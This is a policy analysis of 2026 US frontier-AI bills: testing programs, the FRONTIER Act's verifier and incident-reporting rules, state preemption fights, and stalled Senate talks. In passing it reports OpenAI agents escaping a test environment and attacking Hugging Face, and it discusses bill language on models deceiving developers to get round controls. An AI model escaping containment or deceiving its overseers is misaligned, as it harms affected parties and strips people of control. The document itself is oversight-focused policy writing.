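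The bill is less clear about training than MIRI suggests. Its definition of a developer includes a person who takes "steps to initiate a training run", and the duty to supply materials on request does not depend on deployment, so the department could argue that it may request a model still in training. However, the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a model in its first week of training has not reached that figure. MIRI is right that a developer would not have to volunteer anything, so the department would have to know about a model before it could ask for it.

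The Hugging Face attack fits the bill's definition of loss of control almost exactly. But the bill's ban on deployment would not have applied to OpenAI's agents while the company kept them in its own custody, and the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

### Was the government already testing?

By September 2026, Hawley was presenting the bill as a modest step. "I think the administration is doing some of this informally," he said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He was glad of this but wanted "a little more process" to ensure the testing continued. His letter with Blumenthal, which Axios reported the same day, argued instead that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

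Hawley was right that federal testing existed, and there was more of it than the letter implies. In May 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how well it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

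OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the center since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* therefore counts all five major American frontier companies as participants. Meta also builds large models but is not on that list, and it does not have to join because the program is voluntary.

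The second track was the voluntary 30-day review under Trump's executive order of June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order set up a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The review comes before developers release those models to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not publicly define the models it covers, and nobody outside government checks the decisions.

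On 3 August, the White House finished the details of a voluntary framework for testing whether AI models can hack, described in Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It did not release the document or the metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

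| | CAISI agreements | August 2026 framework | S. 2938 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreements with companies | Executive order | Statute |
| In charge | Commerce Department | NSA and other security agencies | Energy Department |
| Main dangers tested | Cyber, biological, chemical | Hacking | Six kinds of adverse incident, including loss of control |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory above 10²⁶ operations |

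This testing is better described as voluntary and secret than as informal, because it rested on signed agreements and a presidential order. Some senators wanted to know more about its rules, and in August they requested an answer within 30 days on how officials decide that a model is risky enough to restrict its development, release or export (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). S. 2938 would not have given the Energy Department the power to impose such restrictions, so on that point it was milder than the policy the senators were asking about.

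The strongest part of Hawley's argument is that the testing might not last. No statute protected CAISI, and its leadership was already unstable. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic. Policy also changed quickly. In early May 2026, the press reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release, but in June Trump signed an order for a voluntary one. A later president could end that review as easily as Trump ended Biden's reporting rule.

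But S. 2938 would have created a separate program at the Department of Energy rather than making the existing tests permanent. It does not mention CAISI or the NSA, and it does not require the new program to share results or avoid duplicate work. A developer could have submitted the same model to Commerce, the NSA and Energy, but only the Energy tests would have been compulsory, and they would have expired after seven years. The bill Cantwell and Young reintroduced in February 2026 would write CAISI's own testing into law.

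## The FRONTIER Act in the House

The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the House by Obernolte and Trahan, would license private organizations to check developers' safety measures and would stop states from imposing similar rules. Hawley and Blumenthal instead wanted the government to test models itself.

### A 269-page draft, then eleven bills

They released their first version, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists four other members who joined them, two from each party. Obernolte, who holds a graduate degree in AI, had been trying to write a national framework for several years.

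The draft ran to 269 pages because it covered far more than frontier models, with sections on school curricula, scholarships, job losses, cybersecurity and liquid cooling for computers. It would also have written CAISI into law, as Cantwell and Young wanted. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029. CAISI's predecessor operated on $10 million in 2024.

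The draft was so broad that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, and a reluctant chair could have held up the parts that nobody opposed. The sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee that handled its subject. This let the research and training bills move quickly, but the rules for frontier developers now had to win support separately, since members who disliked them could vote for the scholarships alone.

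The same six members introduced the frontier rules on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) presents the bill as a way to prevent such incidents. The breach gave the bill publicity but did not prompt it, since the sponsors' June draft already required developers to report a loss of control over a model.

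### Who is covered

The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as S. 5616 and S. 2938, and places more duties on larger developers. Its financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include the developer's affiliates.

| | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
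| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier |

A startup cannot reach the upper tiers by accident, which addresses much of the concern about incumbents that surrounded earlier bills. It is less clear who falls into the lowest tier. When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the compute used to train that model counts toward the threshold, so the two people who adapted a large downloadable model to answer tax questions could arguably be frontier developers. They would only have to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, which is much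 less than S. 5616 would require. The June draft would have excluded them because it covered only companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue.

The revenue tests miss developers that spend heavily but sell little. A new laboratory that raised $12 billion from investors, spent it all on training, and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier however capable its model was, and it would need no safety framework, auditor or verifier. A test that required either high revenue or high spending would cover it.

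The bill would let the government raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials would have to take account of more efficient algorithms, even though those are a reason to lower a compute threshold. They could not use this power to bring a model like DeepSeek's R1 under the law, even if they concluded it was dangerous.

### Published frameworks and incident reports

A large developer would have a year after enactment to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework would have to state the level of capability at which the company considers a model dangerous, and explain how the company tests for that level, protects the model's weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company would then have to follow its framework, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

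The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

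All frontier developers would have to report a *critical safety incident* within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

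If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control if the agents ran on a model above the compute threshold. The exception for tests applies only to deception, so it would not cover the agents' escape during a test. Incidents involving unreleased models, such as OpenAI's, also count, since the report form has a question about internal use. S. 2938 would not have required OpenAI to report the breach.

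The bill does not define "loss of control". S. 2938 defined the term too broadly, but without a definition, companies may classify the same incident differently. If an agent opens one forbidden file and then stops, one company might report a loss of control and another might log a bug.

The reports would be confidential. From 2028, officials would give Congress and the president a yearly summary that did not identify the companies.

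### Licensed verifiers

Under the bill, an outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework. A very large developer would also have to hire an *independent verification organization*, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records and interview staff, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

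Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that laws cannot keep up with AI and that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science changes. The government would set the standard and could revoke the license of a verifier whose work failed. This arrangement is attractive for a department that would struggle to hire enough engineers, but the standard may not be clear enough to enforce.

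To meet the standard, a company must reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk that remains, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 25, the expected loss is $40 billion and the model fails.

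Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented disaster nearly that precisely, and the bill does not specify whose benefits count or how to weigh lives against money, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The test would also, perversely, allow a company to justify a greater risk to the public by predicting greater benefits. Officials could make rules on how verifiers work to narrow their disagreements, but they could not replace the test.

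The company would choose its own verifier, and presumably pay it, so verifiers would have a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and would revoke a verifier's license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the company ignored. However, verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Someone who was seriously injured, or the family of someone who died, could sue only for willful misconduct and would need clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in property could not sue the verifier at all.

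If a verifier finds a serious weakness and recommends a fix, the company must describe within 14 days what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill does not itself require the company to adopt the fix, but it tells officials to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

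The system would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules for verifiers would be due by 28 August. If the department licensed the first suitable verifier at the end of that year, the largest companies would have until the end of 2028 to hire one.

### The under secretary and emergency orders

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the incident reports. The June draft gave the licensing job to the director of CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, so the under secretary would not be much better protected than the CAISI director who lost his job after four days. The bill authorizes no money beyond fees to cover the registration of large developers.

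The bill's strongest power would let the secretary order a developer to stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

If the secretary concludes on 1 March that a model is about to help someone release a pathogen, and there is no time to warn the company, the secretary can serve a provisional order that day, effective immediately. The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and the secretary then has 30 days to decide. If the secretary upholds the order on 10 April and issues a final one with written findings, that order lasts until 9 July. The secretary can renew it for up to 90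 days at a time but must make a new finding each time. Without a final order, the provisional one would lapse by 15 April.

The company could challenge the final order in federal court in Washington. Until that order came, it could challenge the provisional order there only on constitutional grounds, so it could be shut down for about six weeks without ordinary court review. That is a heavy burden if the secretary is wrong, but waiting six weeks for a court to consider a real emergency would be worse.

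The bill would have allowed federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. This would have stopped a president from using another law to shut down a company without hearings or deadlines, but it would also have stopped officials from acting under another law if this one proved too slow.

The *Los Angeles Times* commentary calls the bill's rules the strongest proposed at the federal level so far, which is true of its rules on companies' internal use of their models but not of its rules on releases. S. 5616 would have let officials prohibit a release because its safeguards were inadequate, even if no catastrophe was imminent. The FRONTIER Act requires companies to publish a report when they release a model, but they don't need approval to release it. An emergency order would also come too late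 for a model that people had already downloaded, because it would bind the developer and those working with the developer, not everyone who has a copy.

### What the preemption clause would displace

The June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have preempted state law by barring states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", whatever the model's size. The ban and the draft's rules on verifiers would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. According to Saxena, Trahan's office named two California laws that the ban would affect. One is AB 2013, under which developers must describe in public, in outline, the data they used to train a model. The other is SB 942, on watermarks for AI content, though the ban would reach only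 parts of it.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no end date. States could not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- What developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them.
- Outside audits, assessments and certification of that work.
- Reports to the government about safety incidents.

States could still pass laws of general application, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children from AI systems, and set rules for their own purchases. Their ordinary negligence law would also remain in force, so the payroll firm in the liability example could still sue. California's training data rule would probably remain in force too, except for disclosures related to catastrophic risk.

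The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws that the clause is "aimed at". The three areas would cover any duties in these laws to publish safety frameworks, submit to outside audits or report incidents, but not provisions on other subjects.

The word "new" makes it uncertain whether the bill would preempt existing state laws. If it means obligations that states create after the federal law takes effect, the California, New York and Illinois laws would survive and only later ones would fall. Three states could then keep rules that the other 47 could not copy, which would be an odd result. This reading also conflicts with the sponsors' summary and is hard to reconcile with the ban on *enforcing* such laws. But a court would interpret the text Congress passed and give limited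 weight to a summary from one member's office. The June draft avoided this problem by forbidding states to "continue in effect" the laws it covered, and adding a few words in markup would settle the question.

### One duty, before and after

Utah's HB 286, proposed in 2026 by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, shows what would change under the FRONTIER Act. It passed a House committee but died in the state senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and large developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days.

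Suppose Utah had enacted the bill, and a large developer realized at noon on 1 March that someone had copied a model's weights. If the theft counted as a safety incident under the state law, the company would have until 16 March to report it to Utah. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to the under secretary of commerce by noon on 4 March. If the sponsors are right about section 9, Utah could no longer enforce its deadline, and the company would send only the federal report.

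In this case the federal rule is stricter. Utah's attorney general could opt in to receive the report and could sue a company that failed to file one, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's suit on hold. But Utah would lose the power to change the rule. Its legislature could not later require companies to report near misses as well, for example, even if Congress never acted on the problem.

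Other parts of Fiefia's bill would probably survive. The clause allows the bill's requirement that large chatbot companies publish plans to protect children, and the bill's provision letting whistleblowers sue falls outside the three areas.

### From a committee room to a rewrite

The companion bills advanced first. In July, the House Science Committee approved those that dealt with research and technology programs. Saxena's report lists 11 approved bills but also gives 11 as the total for the whole package, including bills sent to other committees, so the Science Committee may have approved fewer.

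The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Obernolte and Trahan sit. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill also went to the Science Committee, for the parts within its jurisdiction, and a copy from 9 September lists no later action. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" on 17 September. He hoped for a hearing when the House returned in November and thought the sponsors could then combine the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December.

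That schedule left almost no room for delay, because after a November hearing the committee would still have needed to hold a markup, unless leaders bypassed the committee. Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election. The day before Obernolte spoke, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 other Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards. Liccardo said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor, and he wanted Congress to finish Obernolte's bill.

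The election then gave Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, a reason to wait. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won a new majority of at least 259 seats to 173. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It replaced the ban on state rules with *floor preemption*, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and let states keep more protective ones. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

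Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for companies that use AI to build new AI with little human involvement.

Floor preemption is hard to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal law in one way and weaker in another. Utah's 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal 72 hours. If Utah required reports of near misses within 15 days, a judge would have to decide whether to compare the deadlines or the incidents covered. Comparing one duty at a time would be the most workable answer and would let Utah keep its rule on near misses, but a company operating nationally would then have to track every such difference.

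The rewrite also makes the bill harder to pass in the Senate. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democrats in the new Senate, so even a united party would need four Republicans for cloture. Obernolte's support would help win those votes, but he has less reason to give it if states can still go further than Congress.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Trahan's rewrite had reached a floor vote by 4 December 2026. None of the companion bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, and it is unclear whether leaders took any of them up after the election. The House often passes research and training bills under suspension of the rules, so their status is worth checking again before the term ends.

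### Ceiling or floor

Most of the opposition to the package concerned state laws. ARI, which had welcomed S. 2938, objected as soon as the June draft appeared. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling" (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that the technology industry would use the three-year freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

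*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, had already argued the opposite. In it, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who joined the sponsors, said the draft would set one national standard for how companies develop models "while preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children". She was right that states could still regulate chatbots after release. But a law requiring developers to test models for harm to children before release would have regulated development, so ARI had reason to worry. The July bill addressed this by explicitly protecting state laws about minors.

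Critics sometimes still describe the introduced bill as if it were the draft. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia objected to a three-year preemption provision in the FRONTIER Act because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The introduced text has no three-year limit, which strengthens his argument about the pace of change because states would have to wait for Congress indefinitely. He thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the preemption clause applies to little else, so he is closer to the bill on scope than his objection suggests.

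The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). Its opposition did not bind individual members, but it suggested that Democratic leaders might not supply votes for the package. Trahan responded by leaving room for changes, and told reporters on 9 June that she would not have begun "if I didn't believe that something needs to happen this year" (Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026)). The narrower clause in July and the floor in November both brought the bill closer to what critics in her party wanted, and the second change may have lost her a Republican partner.

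Technology companies want a single national rulebook. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that differing state rules are hardest on smaller businesses and called for "a harmonized national approach". The point about small businesses applies better to state laws on chatbots or age checks than to this bill, because hardly any small firm trains a model above 10²⁶ operations. CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the savings from a clause limited to three duties of frontier developers.

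At the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, proposed a compromise. He argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that ordinary legal rules could then resolve any direct conflicts. If federal law were that strong, states would have less reason to go further, and companies would get something close to one standard. But passing such a law would require members of Congress who think California's rules are already too strict to vote to apply them nationwide.

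The White House might object to the duties themselves. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, whose main duties closely resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. It may have objected to a state writing such rules rather than to the rules, since it has asked Congress for a national standard. But it wanted that standard to be "minimally burdensome", and Trahan's changes make the FRONTIER Act more demanding. If Trump vetoed the act, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

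## Senate talks and a blocked bill in September 2026

While the FRONTIER Act waited in the House, Thune was negotiating a Senate bill with Cruz and Klobuchar. It had an advantage over every earlier proposal because Cruz could give it a markup and Thune, as majority leader, could bring it to the floor. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were asking for restraint, but the three senators still could not agree on a text.

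### The companies ask for rules

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said he had resigned. One reason, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), was that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He thought AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in six months to a year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also wanted more government oversight. Shares in AI companies fell around the world on Monday 14 September.

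The companies had been lobbying Congress for months. In early June, a day after Trump signed his order for a voluntary 30-day review, Altman took an OpenAI blueprint for federal oversight to Capitol Hill. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that the blueprint recommended mandatory review of models and "reverse federalism", under which Congress would build on existing state laws instead of overriding them. Those laws included a relatively strong one in Illinois that Anthropic also supported.

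When a reporter asked Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, whether Congress could pass something that year, she answered, "It's June." Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more say over the final law. Republican critics of the technology industry, such as Hawley, did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a win.

### The terms under discussion

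On 10 September, the senators seemed close to a bill that they might introduce as early as the following week, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). By the next day they disagreed over how far it should go, although Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) still called it the most likely route to action that year.

The senators did not publish a text. Reuters learned the main terms from Senate aides and lobbyists, whom it did not name:

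- Developers would have a *duty of care*, meaning that they must take reasonable precautions to keep their systems from causing harm.
- The Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to prove that it was taking those precautions.
- The secretary could also send government auditors to test a company's products.
- Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe.
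- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

Courts already apply duties of care to doctors, drivers and shopkeepers. With a similar duty for AI, Congress would not have to list precautions that might be out of date within a year. But a company may not know what the law requires until an official or a judge tells it. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Before July 2026, a developer might have thought it reasonable to test whether a model helps with nerve agents but not whether a group of AI agents can break out of a test environment. Leaving out the second test would be hard to defend after the Hugging Face attack.

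The role of the courts was also unsettled. The government might have to persuade a judge before it could block a model, or the secretary might be able to block it and leave the company to sue. Suppose auditors find on 1 March that the model from the licensing example still gives too much help with nerve agents, and the company plans to release it on 8 March. If the government must go to court first, the release goes ahead unless a judge blocks it within the week. If the company must sue, the model stays off the market while the court decides. Requiring the government to go first would be especially risky for a downloadable model, because copies could not be recalled after a later ruling.

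Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on the Thune–Klobuchar bill of the previous Congress, though its reported terms were much stricter.

### Republican leaders disagree

Thune argued that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming" America's position in the AI race. Johnson disagreed, telling CNN on 13 September that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, the country would lose the race to China, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Two days later, he said that the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies could "self-police", and that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development.

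The reported terms of the Senate bill did not include a moratorium. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, had proposed pausing AI development until federal safety rules existed, and Johnson's argument is a reply to him more than to Thune. A duty to take reasonable precautions might delay some releases, but a company already testing its models carefully would lose little time.

Johnson also said that companies could slow down voluntarily. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to rivals that did not. Companies that agreed to slow down together could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. One proposal in Congress would have waived that law so that companies could coordinate on safety standards. Hawley rejected the idea at his hearing on 30 September,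 MeriTalk reported, and also opposed letting companies help write the rules.

Trump was the bigger obstacle. On 14 September, he dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Reuters took his comments that day to mean he would not sign a bill setting new rules.

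He had some evidence for his claim about existing power. In June, according to CNA, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But the power to stop one company when officials choose is different from a rule that makes every company test its models, and it gives companies little idea of what they must do to avoid a suspension.

### Why the talks stalled

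John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said on 15 September that he did not see a solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote". He cited the short time left and other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. The lack of an agreed text probably mattered more than the lack of time, since the Senate did vote on 30 September on a bill about data centers and energy costs.

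Cantwell was not part of the negotiations, although she had given feedback. She opposed a light-touch approach and did not want Congress to override state laws with a weak federal standard. On the Senate floor, she called for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards for the American people". Cruz wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Whether one bill could satisfy both depended on how strong the federal duties were, and Gold's reports suggest that the senators were stuck on that point.

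An agreement with Klobuchar would not have been enough, because Thune needed at least seven Democrats for cloture and others in the party would probably have looked to Cantwell for guidance. John Kennedy, who had asked the three witnesses for specific rules at the 2023 hearing, thought the only realistic option was his own narrow bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch". He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026).

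By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar had both confirmed that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). He was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

### Warner's bill

Later that day, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent. He had introduced it with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill did not yet have a number.

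In July, Sen. Mark Warner had already proposed giving officials early access to frontier models in his Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061. His office's page on the bill (2026) describes it as creating a mandatory testing environment. However, the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* points out that the National Security Agency could only have shared guidance with a developer, which would then have decided what to fix. The bill would therefore have required testing without letting the agency block a model's release.

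This table compares the July bill with the September bill. The July details come from summaries by PolicyRisk (*Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*) and King & Spalding, and the September details come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

| | S. 5061 (July) | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | National Security Agency | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
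| When | At least 21 days before release | At least 45 days before release |
| Officials' main power | Share guidance that companies may follow | Set enforceable technical standards and security controls |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |

The September bill would require a company that planned to release a model on 1 July to give the board access by 17 May, instead of 10 June under the July bill. Developers would also have to put safety plans in place.

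The 45-day rule would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they used a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. The rule on incident reports might have applied, but OpenAI disclosed its agents' role the same month, so a 30-day deadline would have changed little. The board's security controls could have made more difference if they covered how companies contain models during testing.

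S. 5061 also defined a frontier model by what it can do instead of how much computation went into training it. It would have covered a model that performed well on tasks posing serious risks to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. This would have included dangerous models trained with too little computation to meet the 10²⁶ threshold.

### The objection

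Warner told the Senate that his request was "really simple" and that he had pared the bill down as far as possible. He said he had spoken to no member of either party who thought Congress did not need to act. He left out workforce and liability rules because, he said, Congress might never get to them if it did not get safety right.

Cruz objected, blocking Warner's bill. He said he shared the safety concerns and was still working on a catastrophic risk bill with Thune and Klobuchar. He argued that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that federal standards must also deal with state laws. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

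Cruz's worry about the board's authority is reasonable, since a few officials would write the standards, inspect the models and presumably decide who had complied. But the bill he was negotiating would reportedly have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof and send in auditors, so he was already willing to give the department considerable power. The disagreement was mostly about who should make the final decisions.

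The complaint about haste is partly fair, because Warner wanted the Senate to pass an unnumbered bill, with sponsors from only one party, before any committee had considered it. But Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar had also been working out of public view. Cruz could also now give Warner's bill a hearing, which he could not have done for Hawley's in 2023.

Committee approval might not have prevented an objection to the bill. The Commerce Committee had approved the Kids Online Safety Act in August, but Rand Paul blocked it on 30 September when Blumenthal asked for unanimous consent, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

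Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his AI safety bill, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). The Senate passed two of his other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. He had told the AP in mid-September that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". On the day of the objection, Schatz said the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe occurred before the election, and otherwise take up the subject in the lame-duck session.

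### The White House accord

While the Senate declined to consider Warner's bill, Trump and Johnson had lunch with technology executives the bill would have regulated. The guests included Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Not all of them shared Amodei's concerns. Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products.

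That idea became the basis of the accord. Later that day, the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the executives had signed. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and listed steps to take, which Johnson described as strong internal controls with layers of internal and external review. He said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to writing legislation. When reporters asked Trump why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

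Schumer had already said the meeting would be an "utter failure" without real guardrails, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. In the debate on Warner's bill, Schatz doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic hoped to hold its IPO as early as November and reportedly warned investors in its prospectus about existential risks to humanity.

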